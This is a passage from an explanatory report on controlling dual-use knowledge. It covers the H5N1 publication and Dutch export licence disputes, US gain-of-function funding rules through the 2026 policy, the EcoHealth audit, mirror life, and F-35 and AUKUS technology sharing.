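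Sharing the details posed legal as well as technical problems. Fouchier needed a Dutch export licence just to discuss them with a small group of health experts at the WHO meeting in Geneva, and the government attached strict conditions. Regular sharing could have required similar permission for recipients in many countries.

It was also unclear what would stop a recipient from passing the information on. People with security clearances face legal penalties for leaking classified information, but these manuscripts were unclassified and most of the likely recipients were foreign. Their own countries' laws would often have done little to restrain them. Daniel Gerstein, a US Homeland Security official, told a Senate hearing that few countries had export controls or rules for dangerous pathogens, according to CIDRAP News' *Senate committee seeks answers in H5N1 study debate* (2012).

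By April, Holdren was telling Congress that legal and procedural obstacles had prevented officials from setting up a system in time. Board member Michael Imperiale called this a major reason for the March reversal. He told *Nature* that international discussions had found no practical way to share the data selectively, so the board had to choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Both the majority and the minority still wanted a way to give sensitive results to selected people, so the 12–6 vote does not show that twelve members thought full publication was ideal.

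The flu researchers did not get a system for restricted sharing that year. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), from November, describes the choice as "binary" and says that no system existed for sharing such findings on a need-to-know basis. Microsoft and its partners avoided this problem by arranging tiered access before they published their protein research. The flu researchers had to look for a similar arrangement after their papers became an international controversy.

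### How redaction brought in export controls

Fouchier and Kawaoka weakened their claim to the American fundamental research exemption when they agreed to leave details out, because the exemption requires an intention to publish. CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), citing National Public Radio, reports that American and Dutch export controls took effect because the authors were no longer sharing all their data.

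Redacting dangerous details to prevent misuse also made them harder to send to people with a legitimate need for them. Orr used the H5N1 collaborations in *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations* to remind life scientists that export rules could affect them. Orr worked for BIS, which administers the American dual-use rules.

The American restrictions no longer applied after the board supported full publication, but the Netherlands still demanded a licence, even though Fouchier wanted to publish everything. The Dutch government applied the EU's narrower exemption, under which a plan to publish made no difference, and its officials argued that Fouchier's research had a practical aim. Redaction therefore explains the American restrictions better than the Dutch ones.

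### The Dutch licence

H5N1 was on the EU's list of controlled pathogens, which also covered related technology. The government considered sending the manuscript to *Science* in the United States an export. Fouchier believed his work was basic research and needed no licence.

On 17 April 2012, *Nature* reported that Fouchier planned to submit his H5N1 paper without an export licence. According to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012), he argued that once *Science* had the manuscript, the First Amendment to the US Constitution would protect its right to publish, and the Dutch government could no longer stop it. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said. A ministry spokeswoman replied that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000.

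Two days later, a Socialist member of the Dutch parliament asked the government to lift its "publication ban". According to the lower house's record of the debate, *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (Tweede Kamer, 2012), Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for export licences, denied that there was a ban. He said Fouchier had to apply for a licence like anyone else and could appeal if he disliked the decision. Fouchier had a finished paper but no licence yet, so the distinction probably meant little to him.

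On 23 April the Dutch government held the broader discussion that it had found lacking in Geneva. Thirty experts in health, science, security and non-proliferation, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, came to The Hague. The government also invited representatives of Indonesia, Vietnam, Japan, Britain and the United States. The meeting was meant to inform the Dutch decision and made no recommendations.

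Fouchier applied for a licence the next day, under protest, and received it on 27 April. Bleker (2012) announced the decision to parliament in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, saying he had taken account of the American board's advice and the US government's decision to accept it. The Netherlands had insisted on making its own decision, but it reached the same one as Washington a week later. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

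### The court rulings of 2013 and 2015

Erasmus Medical Center sued the government even though it had received the licence. The center regarded the case as a point of principle for scientific research, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013).

Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* describes the arguments before the district court in Haarlem. Fouchier said his team wanted to understand the basic genetics of airborne transmission. He also argued that the work was in the public domain, because scientists had been publishing techniques for modifying flu viruses since 2000. The government replied that individual stages of the project had practical objectives, whatever its overall purpose. It added that the team had used known methods to produce new results, and that the journals'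 decision to publish the papers confirmed this.

In September 2013 the court ruled for the government. It held that making H5N1 transmissible through the air was "a practical goal" (CIDRAP News, *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, 2013) and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work counted as basic research. It interpreted the exemptions narrowly because the regulation was meant to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The court accepted that licensing could delay science but gave more weight to preventing proliferation.

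Researchers worried about the practical consequences. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information on the listed pathogens. The list did not include H7N9, a different bird flu virus that had infected 135 people and killed 43 that year, so a scientist could need a licence for a paper on H5N1 but not for a similar paper on H7N9. Fouchier noted that the ruling would therefore not affect his planned work on H7N9.

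He appealed, and in July 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the 2013 ruling on procedural grounds. Erasmus had received an unconditional licence and lost nothing except legal fees. Winning could not improve its position, so the district court should never have heard the case. The appeal judges did not say whether the lower court had interpreted the exemption correctly.

The ruling against Fouchier no longer stood, but the government still believed that the courts had vindicated its approach. In Arms Control Law's 2015 interview *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, the biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen said that most people thought scientists still needed to apply for a licence. A researcher who wanted a judge to settle the matter would have to go to court before applying or after being refused.

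The courts left several other questions open. Van der Bruggen thought a paper in a Dutch journal should not formally need an export licence, but the internet would make it available outside the EU almost immediately. It was also unclear how the rules applied to conference talks. Charatsis asks who the exporter is when an author sends a manuscript to an editor, who forwards it to reviewers in other countries. In Fouchier's case, the government treated the author as the exporter because he could withdraw the paper before publication.

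Van der Bruggen and his colleagues had advised the government to set up a permanent commission that scientists could consult about dual-use research. The government declined in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent and that dual-use research raised questions beyond export control.

### The arguments over publication

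Supporters of publication hoped above all that it would improve surveillance. The mutations that Fouchier's team identified had each already appeared in wild viruses, so health officials could watch for them occurring together. The minority on the American board doubted that this would work, because a wild virus might become transmissible in another way and officials who concentrated on the published mutations might miss it. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch such a virus before it spread. Kawaoka suggested looking for the traits that mutations produce rather than for specific mutations. That approach would meet part of the objection, but it would also make an exact list of mutations less essential.

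The board's majority thought the findings could also help governments decide which vaccines to develop and whether to maintain their stockpiles. However, the most important finding for vaccine planning was that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and the redacted papers would still have included it. The case for releasing the rest depended more on its use in later research and on keeping the trust of countries that supplied viruses. The majority feared those countries would see American redaction as withholding information that could protect their people.

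Fouchier's argument about existing techniques also applied outside the courtroom, because redaction would protect little if much of the knowledge was already available. But publication could still spare a malicious reader from finding out which steps worked by trial. The Congressional Research Service acknowledged that publication might help people who lacked the skill to do the original research, though they would still need additional technical knowledge.

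Opponents of secrecy thought terrorists were unlikely to try to make such a virus. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer in March 2012, Henk van Gerven, the Socialist who later asked the government to lift its ban, argued that doing so required specialised equipment and that terrorists had more effective options. His argument is more reassuring about amateurs than about a government weapons programme or a trained virologist. The Congressional Research Service found no generally accepted way to calculate the probabilities, and the board admitted that its assessments depended on "informed but subjective judgments".

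An accidental release could be as serious as an attack. In the same debate, another member pointed out that the SARS virus had escaped from a high-security laboratory in 2004 and foot-and-mouth virus from another in 2007. Publishing the methods could encourage more laboratories to repeat the experiments, each with some chance of a leak. But redacting a paper would not make the virus already in Rotterdam any safer. The risk of accidents is therefore a stronger argument for reviewing experiments before they begin than for redacting papers. Later American funding rules were meant to ensure such early review.

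Publication is also irreversible, whereas the journals could print withheld details later. The usual reply is that delay can do harm too, because a natural pandemic might arrive while health officials were still waiting for the information. The board suggested in its November draft that it might be appropriate to delay publishing a finding until countermeasures were effective and widely available. Microsoft and its partners did this with their protein research, but their software fixes took only ten months. Developing, testing and producing enough vaccine for an H5N1 pandemic could have taken far longer.

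## Control of gain-of-function research funded across borders since 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. In debates about biosecurity, the term usually means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts, as the H5N1 experiments did. When the debate over those experiments began in 2011, the work was finished and the main remaining decision was how much to publish. The US government has since tried to make decisions about such research earlier, when scientists apply for funding.

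A funder can refuse a grant without any power to censor, and it can do so before there is a dangerous result to contain. It can also attach conditions to work in another country. However, it has to judge an experiment before anyone knows the outcome, and it has little influence over scientists who can find money elsewhere.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

On 17 October 2014, the White House announced a pause in new funding for gain-of-function projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that had already caused deadly outbreaks in people.

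The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, published a framework for deciding which projects to fund. The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that researchers had made more dangerous and that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Klotz and Koblentz, who were on an arms control group's panel of scientists, called the framework's principles reasonable but thought the review process needed strengthening.

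Programme staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which had paid for the H5N1 experiments, first looked for proposals involving a potential pandemic pathogen. A committee of NIAID staff then decided whether the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) needed to review a project. HHS reviewers therefore depended on referrals from the agency that wanted to fund the work.

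Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of gain-of-function research, reports that the HHS panel reviewed only "a handful" of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The small number could mean that few proposals were dangerous or that NIH referred too few. NIAID had told its staff to "err on the side of inclusion", but they still had to predict what an experiment would produce.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

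In May 2014, five months before the pause, NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied diseases passing from wildlife to people. The project examined the risk of new coronaviruses emerging from bats, and NIH eventually awarded it about $3.7 million. EcoHealth passed some of this to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China as a subaward, a smaller grant paid out of the main one. NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan institute, so EcoHealth was responsible for monitoring its work.

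According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), in May 2016 NIAID noticed from a progress report that EcoHealth's project might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that its experiments were very unlikely to produce a dangerous virus. It offered to stop work and tell NIAID if any of the modified viruses grew much better than expected.

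In July, NIAID decided that the experiments, which combined parts of different coronaviruses, were not subject to the pause, and it made EcoHealth's offer a condition of the grant. In 2018, it decided not to refer the project to HHS under the new framework. The revised terms required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if a virus grew better than the natural strain by more than one log (a factor of ten).

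EcoHealth's report on the year ending in May 2019 was due that September. EcoHealth started a draft in NIH's online system in July 2019 but did not submit the report until August 2021, after NIH asked for it. NIH's parent department required staff to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline, but the auditors found no sign that anyone followed up for almost two years.

When NIH finally read the report, it concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had passed the tenfold limit and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. EcoHealth disputed that the virus had shown enhanced growth. It also said it had described the same experiment in the previous year's report, but NIH could not confirm this. The auditors agreed with NIH that a progress report did not count as immediate notification, but found that NIH had never clearly explained how or how quickly EcoHealth should notify it.

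The inspector general did not assess the science or decide whether the experiments were gain-of-function research, so the audit does not settle whether NIH should have referred the project to HHS. The inspector general did recommend that NIH check whether NIAID's staff were including doubtful cases as instructed.

NIH also mishandled the grant's termination. In April 2020 it told EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute, and five days later it terminated the whole grant "for convenience", a reason federal rules did not allow. The letter did not explain how to appeal. In July NIH withdrew the termination, reinstated the grant and immediately suspended it. NIH also awarded EcoHealth two new grants that year, one in June for research in Southeast Asia and one in September for research in Bangladesh.

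NIH wanted an outside team to inspect the Wuhan laboratory and asked EcoHealth for its biosafety reports. EcoHealth could not obtain the scientific documentation NIH wanted from the institute. The institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years, but the auditors found that it stopped after COVID-19 broke out.

The audit recommended that NIH consider referring the institute for debarment, a ban on receiving federal money. HHS debarred the institute for ten years in September 2023. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024, then debarred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years in January 2025.

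These failures of oversight are separate from the question of how COVID-19 began, because a funder needs to know what its grantees are doing whether or not an outbreak follows. The origin of the virus remains unresolved. Some people suspect a laboratory accident, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe the experiments in the two disputed progress reports were associated with the virus that caused the pandemic.

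### What a funder can enforce abroad

NIH could stop funding the research, but it had no power to enter a laboratory in China or take its records. Its strongest penalty was debarment, which excludes an institution from future American funding and so matters only to one that wants that funding. Debarring the Wuhan institute did not produce the missing records. EcoHealth had more reason to comply because it depended heavily on government money, but it could not force its Chinese partner to cooperate either.

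While the partnership was working, NIH could have overseen it better without any powers over a foreign laboratory. It could have defined "immediately", asked for the overdue report in October 2019, and required copies of important laboratory records during the project. It could also have discovered that, for at least five years, EcoHealth had not publicly disclosed its subawards, which federal law required it to do.

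The problem extended well beyond EcoHealth. In the 2022 financial year, NIH awarded about $257 million to 224 foreign recipients. Another audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required Audit Reports for Foreign Grant Recipients*, gives its main finding in its title. The missing financial audits suggest that NIH often failed to enforce even routine grant conditions, though they do not show that anyone was doing dangerous experiments.

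### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024, the White House announced new rules for pathogen research, partly because of the pandemic and concern about American-funded work in Wuhan. More studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that it was much clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not receive detailed information about the risky projects.

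Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy on gain-of-function research, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for the policy to be replaced. NIH then withdrew its instructions for implementing it, after universities had already made plans to comply.

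The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) directed officials to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It also directed them to suspend such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The following month, NIH applied these restrictions even to collaborations it did not fund, according to its notice reproduced in the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*.

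The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but it took more than fourteen months. The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026, replacing the 2024 policy and the earlier guidance from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The new policy prohibits federal funding for some research, whereas the earlier rules had mainly required extra review for risky projects.

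| Type of life sciences research | Federal funding under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, in any country | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after an independent body reviews it to make sure it does not meet the definition |
| Any research in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
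| Other research that could threaten public health, safety or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |

An experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, helping it resist treatment or evade detection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The original H5N1 experiments, in Rotterdam as well as Wisconsin, would almost certainly be ineligible for American funding today, as would the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus.

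The rules for foreign partners apply to "life sciences research", which covers all of biology, so even a harmless study of plant genetics at a laboratory in China cannot receive federal money. The ban on institutions and individuals of concern applies to their work outside the United States, unlike the deemed export rule, which covers foreign researchers inside the country. A laboratory in the Netherlands can still receive a grant if it meets American safety and security standards. The United States therefore still uses funding to apply its rules abroad, as it did with Fouchier's laboratory.

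Several provisions address weaknesses seen in the EcoHealth case. Researchers who think their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The new review body is supposed to be independent of the agency that wants to fund the project, and normally has 90 days to make a recommendation. It can audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is outside the rules. Institutions that break the rules can lose existing funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years.

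However, the researcher still makes the first judgement. An independent reviewer can correct a bad decision only if the project reaches the reviewer or happens to be audited. An American university can check its own laboratories but may struggle to obtain records from a partner abroad.

The policy covers finished papers in less detail. A project's risk plan may require the scientists to warn a journal before submitting a manuscript. Journals "could consider" reviewing sensitive papers more strictly, but the policy does not require it. If a plan also requires government approval to publish, the researchers could lose the American fundamental research exemption from export controls, which still apply under the policy.

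Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance to institutions. Universities and other research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to establish their own review committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says projects NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous must stay paused until both the guidance and the review body are ready. They were still paused in early September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

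### Do national limits reduce the risk?

A funding ban clearly reduces risk if an experiment could not go ahead without American money. High-containment laboratories are expensive to build and run, so scientists cannot always find another sponsor. A ban also prevents the United States from paying for dangerous work it cannot properly supervise.

When the US government won't fund an experiment, another government or a private donor can sometimes pay for it. The 2026 policy prohibits only federal funding, and it states that stopping all such research by American institutions would require a new law. Research institutions that receive federal funding for life sciences must report relevant privately funded experiments to the government each year. The policy encourages but does not require institutions without federal funding to adopt similar safeguards, although refusing could make it harder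 for them to win federal grants later.

Scientists in China do not need NIH's permission to do research with Chinese money. If NIH stops funding an experiment and it continues there, the United States loses its right to progress reports and its chance to set safety conditions. The EcoHealth grant shows that these rights can be of little use in a crisis. Still, a progress report prompted NIAID to question the project in 2016, and NIH learned of the disputed experiment from another, though far too late.

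It is hard to know how much research would move abroad. The 2014 pause covered only some experiments on three kinds of virus, and the 2026 policy is too recent to offer useful evidence. A drop in American projects would not by itself show that the world was safer, because scientists might continue the work in places that publish less about it. The administration has urged other countries to adopt similar restrictions, as MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* reports, but the policy cannot require them to.

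### Vague definitions and lost surveillance

Microbiologists mainly object that the definitions could cover ordinary research. Changing which animals a virus can infect is one of the seven outcomes, and scientists do this when they adapt human viruses to mice to test vaccines and drugs. Such an experiment is prohibited only if it could cause serious harm to society. Researchers may still avoid it if they cannot predict how a reviewer will judge that risk and their university could lose its funding over a mistake.

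The suspensions in 2025 give this complaint some support. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the US government paused 40 projects and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The government also stopped some antibody research. It applied the executive order's definition in pausing these projects. The new policy's review could still clear them, but the scientists have already lost more than a year.

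Even Lipsitch, who supports tighter control and thought the 2024 rules were fairly clear, is unsure how the policy will work. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he says that the ways officials could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness, says the policy replaces several subjective sets of rules with "a single, clear standard". Under the policy, an experiment has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome only if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. This definition helps, but experts can still disagree about which outcomes are likely enough to count.

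A list of named pathogens would be easier to follow, but it would have gaps, as the European export list did when it left out H7N9. The American policy omits such a list so that it can cover new threats. Published examples of permitted and prohibited experiments would probably reduce the uncertainty without creating those gaps.

The other objection is that such experiments help with surveillance and vaccine planning, as supporters of the H5N1 papers argued. The American Society for Microbiology warns that shutting down such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wants more investment in safe facilities and training instead.

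The government replies that the policy does not prohibit essential medical products or countermeasures. The policy also allows a faster review, within 30 days, for some emergency and national security research. These provisions protect vaccine development better than they protect exploratory studies of how a virus might evolve, because those studies have to begin before anyone has declared an emergency. But a wild virus may not evolve along the route scientists found in a laboratory, as the minority on the American biosecurity board argued in 2012. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the experiment, and especially on whether safer methods, such as studying natural samples or harmless parts of a virus, could answer the same question.

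### The warning about mirror life

*Confronting risks of mirror life*, a December 2024 article in *Science* by Adamala and 37 colleagues from several countries, warned against creating mirror bacteria, which no one had yet done. Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

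Immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror version. The viruses and other organisms that normally limit bacterial populations might not be able to attack it either. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. They thought that building one was at least a decade away.

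Some members of the group had been working towards mirror cells. The group recommended that funders not support the creation of mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. It did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, some of which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Publishing the warning carried some risk because it told malicious readers about a possible weapon. But other researchers were openly interested in making mirror cells, and they had to know about the danger to take account of it. There was also no working method to withhold, whereas the H5N1 papers described viruses that already existed and how to make them. The group could explain why nobody should create mirror bacteria without giving instructions for making them, although a detailed account of the danger might still help someone choose what to pursue.

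The 2026 US policy adopted part of the recommendation by counting the creation of mirror organisms as a harmful outcome under its funding ban. Purely computational studies can still receive federal money unless they involve an institution or person of concern. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September 2026, and scientists were divided over a ban.

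## Joint defence technology: the F-35 and AUKUS

The F-35 is an American fighter aircraft whose shape and materials make it hard for radar to detect. The United States developed it with eight allies, and it is the Defense Department's largest procurement programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2022). AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Its members plan to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and to develop other advanced military technology together.

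Nobody expected either project to publish its results, so the members mostly had to decide which ally could see what. Both projects used tiered access. F-35 countries received different rights according to how much they paid, while AUKUS vets individual companies and lists the technologies those companies still need a licence to exchange.

### What the F-35 partners paid for

By 2003 the eight partner countries had promised more than $4.5 billion, about 14% of the cost of developing the F-35. *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, sets out what each country received.

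| Level | Members and agreed contributions | Staff in the programme office | Permitted use of project data |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | United Kingdom, $2.06 billion | 10 | Work on any version of the F-35 |
| II | Italy, $1.03 billion | 5 | Work on two of the three versions |
| II | Netherlands, $800 million | 3 | Work on one version, and on the older F-16 |
| III | Turkey, $175 million; Australia and Canada, $150 million each; Denmark and Norway, $125 million each | 1 each | The joint development project only |
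| Security cooperation participant | Israel and Singapore, about $50 million each | None | Studying whether the aircraft would meet their needs |

Partners that contributed more mainly gained influence. British officials helped set the aircraft's requirements, weigh performance against cost and choose the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, while Level III partners had no direct vote on requirements. A country's partnership level also affected how it could use information it already had. Britain could use project data to design or maintain its own F-35s, but Turkey could use it only for its part in the development project.

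Partners had more equal access to information. Most of the programme's documents were in an unclassified database, and staff from all eight countries could read most of it. Some files were open only to Americans or to a particular design team. Lockheed Martin kept a separate database, where partners could see only what their export approvals and the US National Disclosure Policy allowed. That policy governs which military information the United States releases to foreign governments, and a country could not avoid it by paying more.

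Earlier joint weapons programmes often gave each country's companies work in proportion to what that country paid. F-35 suppliers were supposed to compete instead, to keep costs down. But governments needed contracts to justify the expense at home, and in at least one case Lockheed Martin promised a foreign company enough work to meet much of its country's expectations.

Contracts also spread technology, because a supplier cannot make a part without knowing its design. The first phase of the programme needed more than 400 export authorisations and amendments, and officials expected the next phase to need over 1,000. One partner complained that some of its companies could not get a licence in time to bid. In 2002 the State Department approved an umbrella authorisation that let American companies make agreements with more than 200 suppliers in partner countries. It covered only unclassified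 data and excluded sensitive information about stealth, radar and propulsion. Officials approved the first agreement under it in four working days, but a later GAO review, *Joint Strike Fighter*, found that companies had made limited use of the authorisation.

GAO warned that a tight schedule could push officials into approving exports without proper review. Some Defense Department officials confirmed that the programme's goals had influenced decisions about what to release, even though existing disclosure policy should have shaped those goals. The later review found that officials were deciding whether to release classified technology as each question arose. Partners therefore had to invest before they knew everything they would receive.

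### The dispute over source code

Britain wanted to be able to repair and upgrade its F-35s in wartime without waiting for American permission, an ability its ministers called "operational sovereignty". This seemed to require the source code, the human-readable form of the aircraft's software. The Aviationist's *F-35 JSF not an open source platform* (2009) puts it at eight million lines. Britain already had some access to the technology. A minister told Parliament that by May 2003 it had signed ten technical assistance agreements relevant to the development phase, covering areas such as flight controls, electronic warfare and software (Hansard, 2003). However, an agreement to exchange some information about software did not guarantee access to the code.

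Britain warned the United States about American export restrictions in late 2005. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told American senators that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the technology it needed. That May, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" its F-35s, according to FlightGlobal's *UK offered operational sovereignty*. Their officials still had to work out the details.

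In December the House of Commons Defence Committee recommended that Britain refuse to sign the next agreement unless it received guarantees by the end of the year. If the guarantees did not come, the committee said, the Ministry of Defence should put most of its effort into finding another aircraft, FlightGlobal reported. Britain had already spent £560 million on the programme and was planning two aircraft carriers around the jet, so leaving would have been expensive.

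Drayson signed on 12 December 2006. He said he had received the "necessary assurances" that day, according to *Lord Drayson signs joint strike fighter deal* (politics.co.uk, 2006). Britain had still not committed to buying any aircraft (DefenceTalk, 2006). By threatening to leave, Britain had won a promise about what it would be able to do with its jets, but Bush and Blair's statement did not say that it would get the source code.

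In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would not give the code to any partner. Moore, Young and colleagues (2010), in *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*, argued that this reopened a dispute the two leaders had settled. They thought other countries would wonder what to expect if the United States treated its closest ally this way. The Ministry of Defence, however, said it had the data it needed for the time being and was confident of receiving what it would later need for operational sovereignty.

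*US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009), an article from the news site DoD Buzz, gives one reason for the refusal. An unnamed observer of the programme said Americans were worried about citizens of other European Union countries who worked for Britain. A single anonymous comment is weak evidence, but an employee's nationality does matter a great deal under American arms export rules. There were also practical reasons to keep the code in one place, since anyone who had it could look for weaknesses in the aircraft, and the jets might no longer work well together if each country rewrote its own copy.

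By then Britain had little leverage. It also wanted the US Senate to approve a treaty that would exempt much of its defence trade from American export licences. A congressional source told DoD Buzz that Britain would seem to endanger the special relationship if it obtained the treaty and then abandoned the F-35 over the code.

The United States said it would set up a facility to develop the F-35's software and send upgrades to every country that flew the aircraft, instead of sharing the source code. Partners could adapt the mission data, the files that help the aircraft identify the radars, missiles and other aircraft it encounters. These files are separate from the source code, as a dictionary is separate from the word processor that uses it.

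Britain, Australia and Canada set up a joint laboratory for this work at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and Norway and Italy share another there. If British intelligence learns about a new enemy radar, staff can add it to Britain's own files without seeing the code that processes them. They cannot use the files to change how the aircraft combines information from its sensors, or to add a weapon that the software does not support. Those changes depend on the common upgrades, and the laboratories themselves are on an American base. Partners get much of the flexibility they need in wartime, but much less independence than Drayson's language suggested.

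### Turkey's removal in 2019

Turkey joined the F-35 programme as a Level III partner and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Its companies made more than 900 parts, including sections of the fuselage. On 12 July 2019 it received the first components of the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The United States feared that Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the F-35, and on 17 July the White House announced that Turkey could not stay in the programme.

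Turkey soon lost its access. Its pilots and mechanics had to stop training in the United States, and its staff had to leave the programme office by the end of July. Turkey had formally accepted its first jets in 2018, but they were in the United States for training and never went to Turkey. The US Air Force later bought eight aircraft built for the Turkish order. Congress also restricted spending on the delivery of F-35s and related equipment to Turkey, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2018).

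Removing Turkish companies from the supply chain took much longer. The Defense Department estimated that Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in future work and that moving production elsewhere would cost the United States over $500 million. The department had hoped to finish by March 2020, but later decided to keep accepting Turkish parts under existing contracts until 2022, even though Turkey could not buy the aircraft.

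Turkey objected that the decision was unfair and had no legitimate basis, but no partner had been promised permanent membership. Each phase had its own agreement, and GAO had noted in 2003 that taking part in one did not guarantee a place in the next. ITER's members, by contrast, have no procedure for expelling one another, and a country that leaves keeps its licences.

After Turkey was expelled from the F-35 programme, its engineers still knew how to make the parts. Turkey's data rights had covered only the joint project, but the United States would have found it hard to tell whether a Turkish company was applying that knowledge to another aircraft. The most sensitive information was safer because Turkey had never received it. The United States had withheld the source code from every partner, and it still had Turkey's jets. If Turkey had already taken its F-35s home, Washington could have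 withheld software upgrades and spare parts, but it could not have stopped Turkey from examining the aircraft.

### How a licence-free transfer works under AUKUS

AUKUS has two parts. Pillar I covers nuclear-powered submarines. The United States had previously shared their propulsion technology only with Britain, under the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement. Pillar II covers undersea, hypersonic and electronic warfare, as well as cyber, quantum and AI technology.

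Much of this work falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for arms exports, which the State Department administers. The rules still apply after an item leaves the country. *The trojan submarine* (Esau, 2024) explains that a foreign company needs permission each time it passes on a controlled component, even inside a much larger product of its own. Some companies avoid American parts for this reason.

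The treaty that Britain wanted in 2009 came into force in 2012, and a similar one with Australia followed in 2013. Both allowed some licence-free trade between approved companies, but only for products the governments would use. Companies reportedly made little use of the treaties.

In December 2023 Congress ordered a broader exemption, provided that Britain and Australia had export controls "at least comparable" to American ones. The State Department decided in August 2024 that they did, and the exemption, section 126.7 of the ITAR, took effect on 1 September. An American company that wants to send the drawings for an underwater sensor to a manufacturer in Adelaide, for example, has to make several checks listed in eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, the US government's online text of the regulation.

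1. The American company must have registered with the State Department and be eligible to export. The Australian manufacturer must be an Authorised User, which means that it has accepted the programme's conditions, passed a government review and appears on an official list. British and Australian national government departments also qualify.
2. The transfer must be to or within the territory of the three countries. A separate exemption covers some equipment for contractors who support their armed forces elsewhere.
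3. The sensor and its drawings must not be on the Excluded Technologies List. If they are, the company has to use another exemption or apply for a licence.
4. The transfer must be below the value at which the government has to notify Congress, and it must not involve manufacturing significant military equipment abroad. For close allies, the usual threshold is $25 million for major equipment and $100 million for other defence articles and services.
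5. The company must include a statement with the shipment that restricts where the goods may go, and keep records of the transfer.

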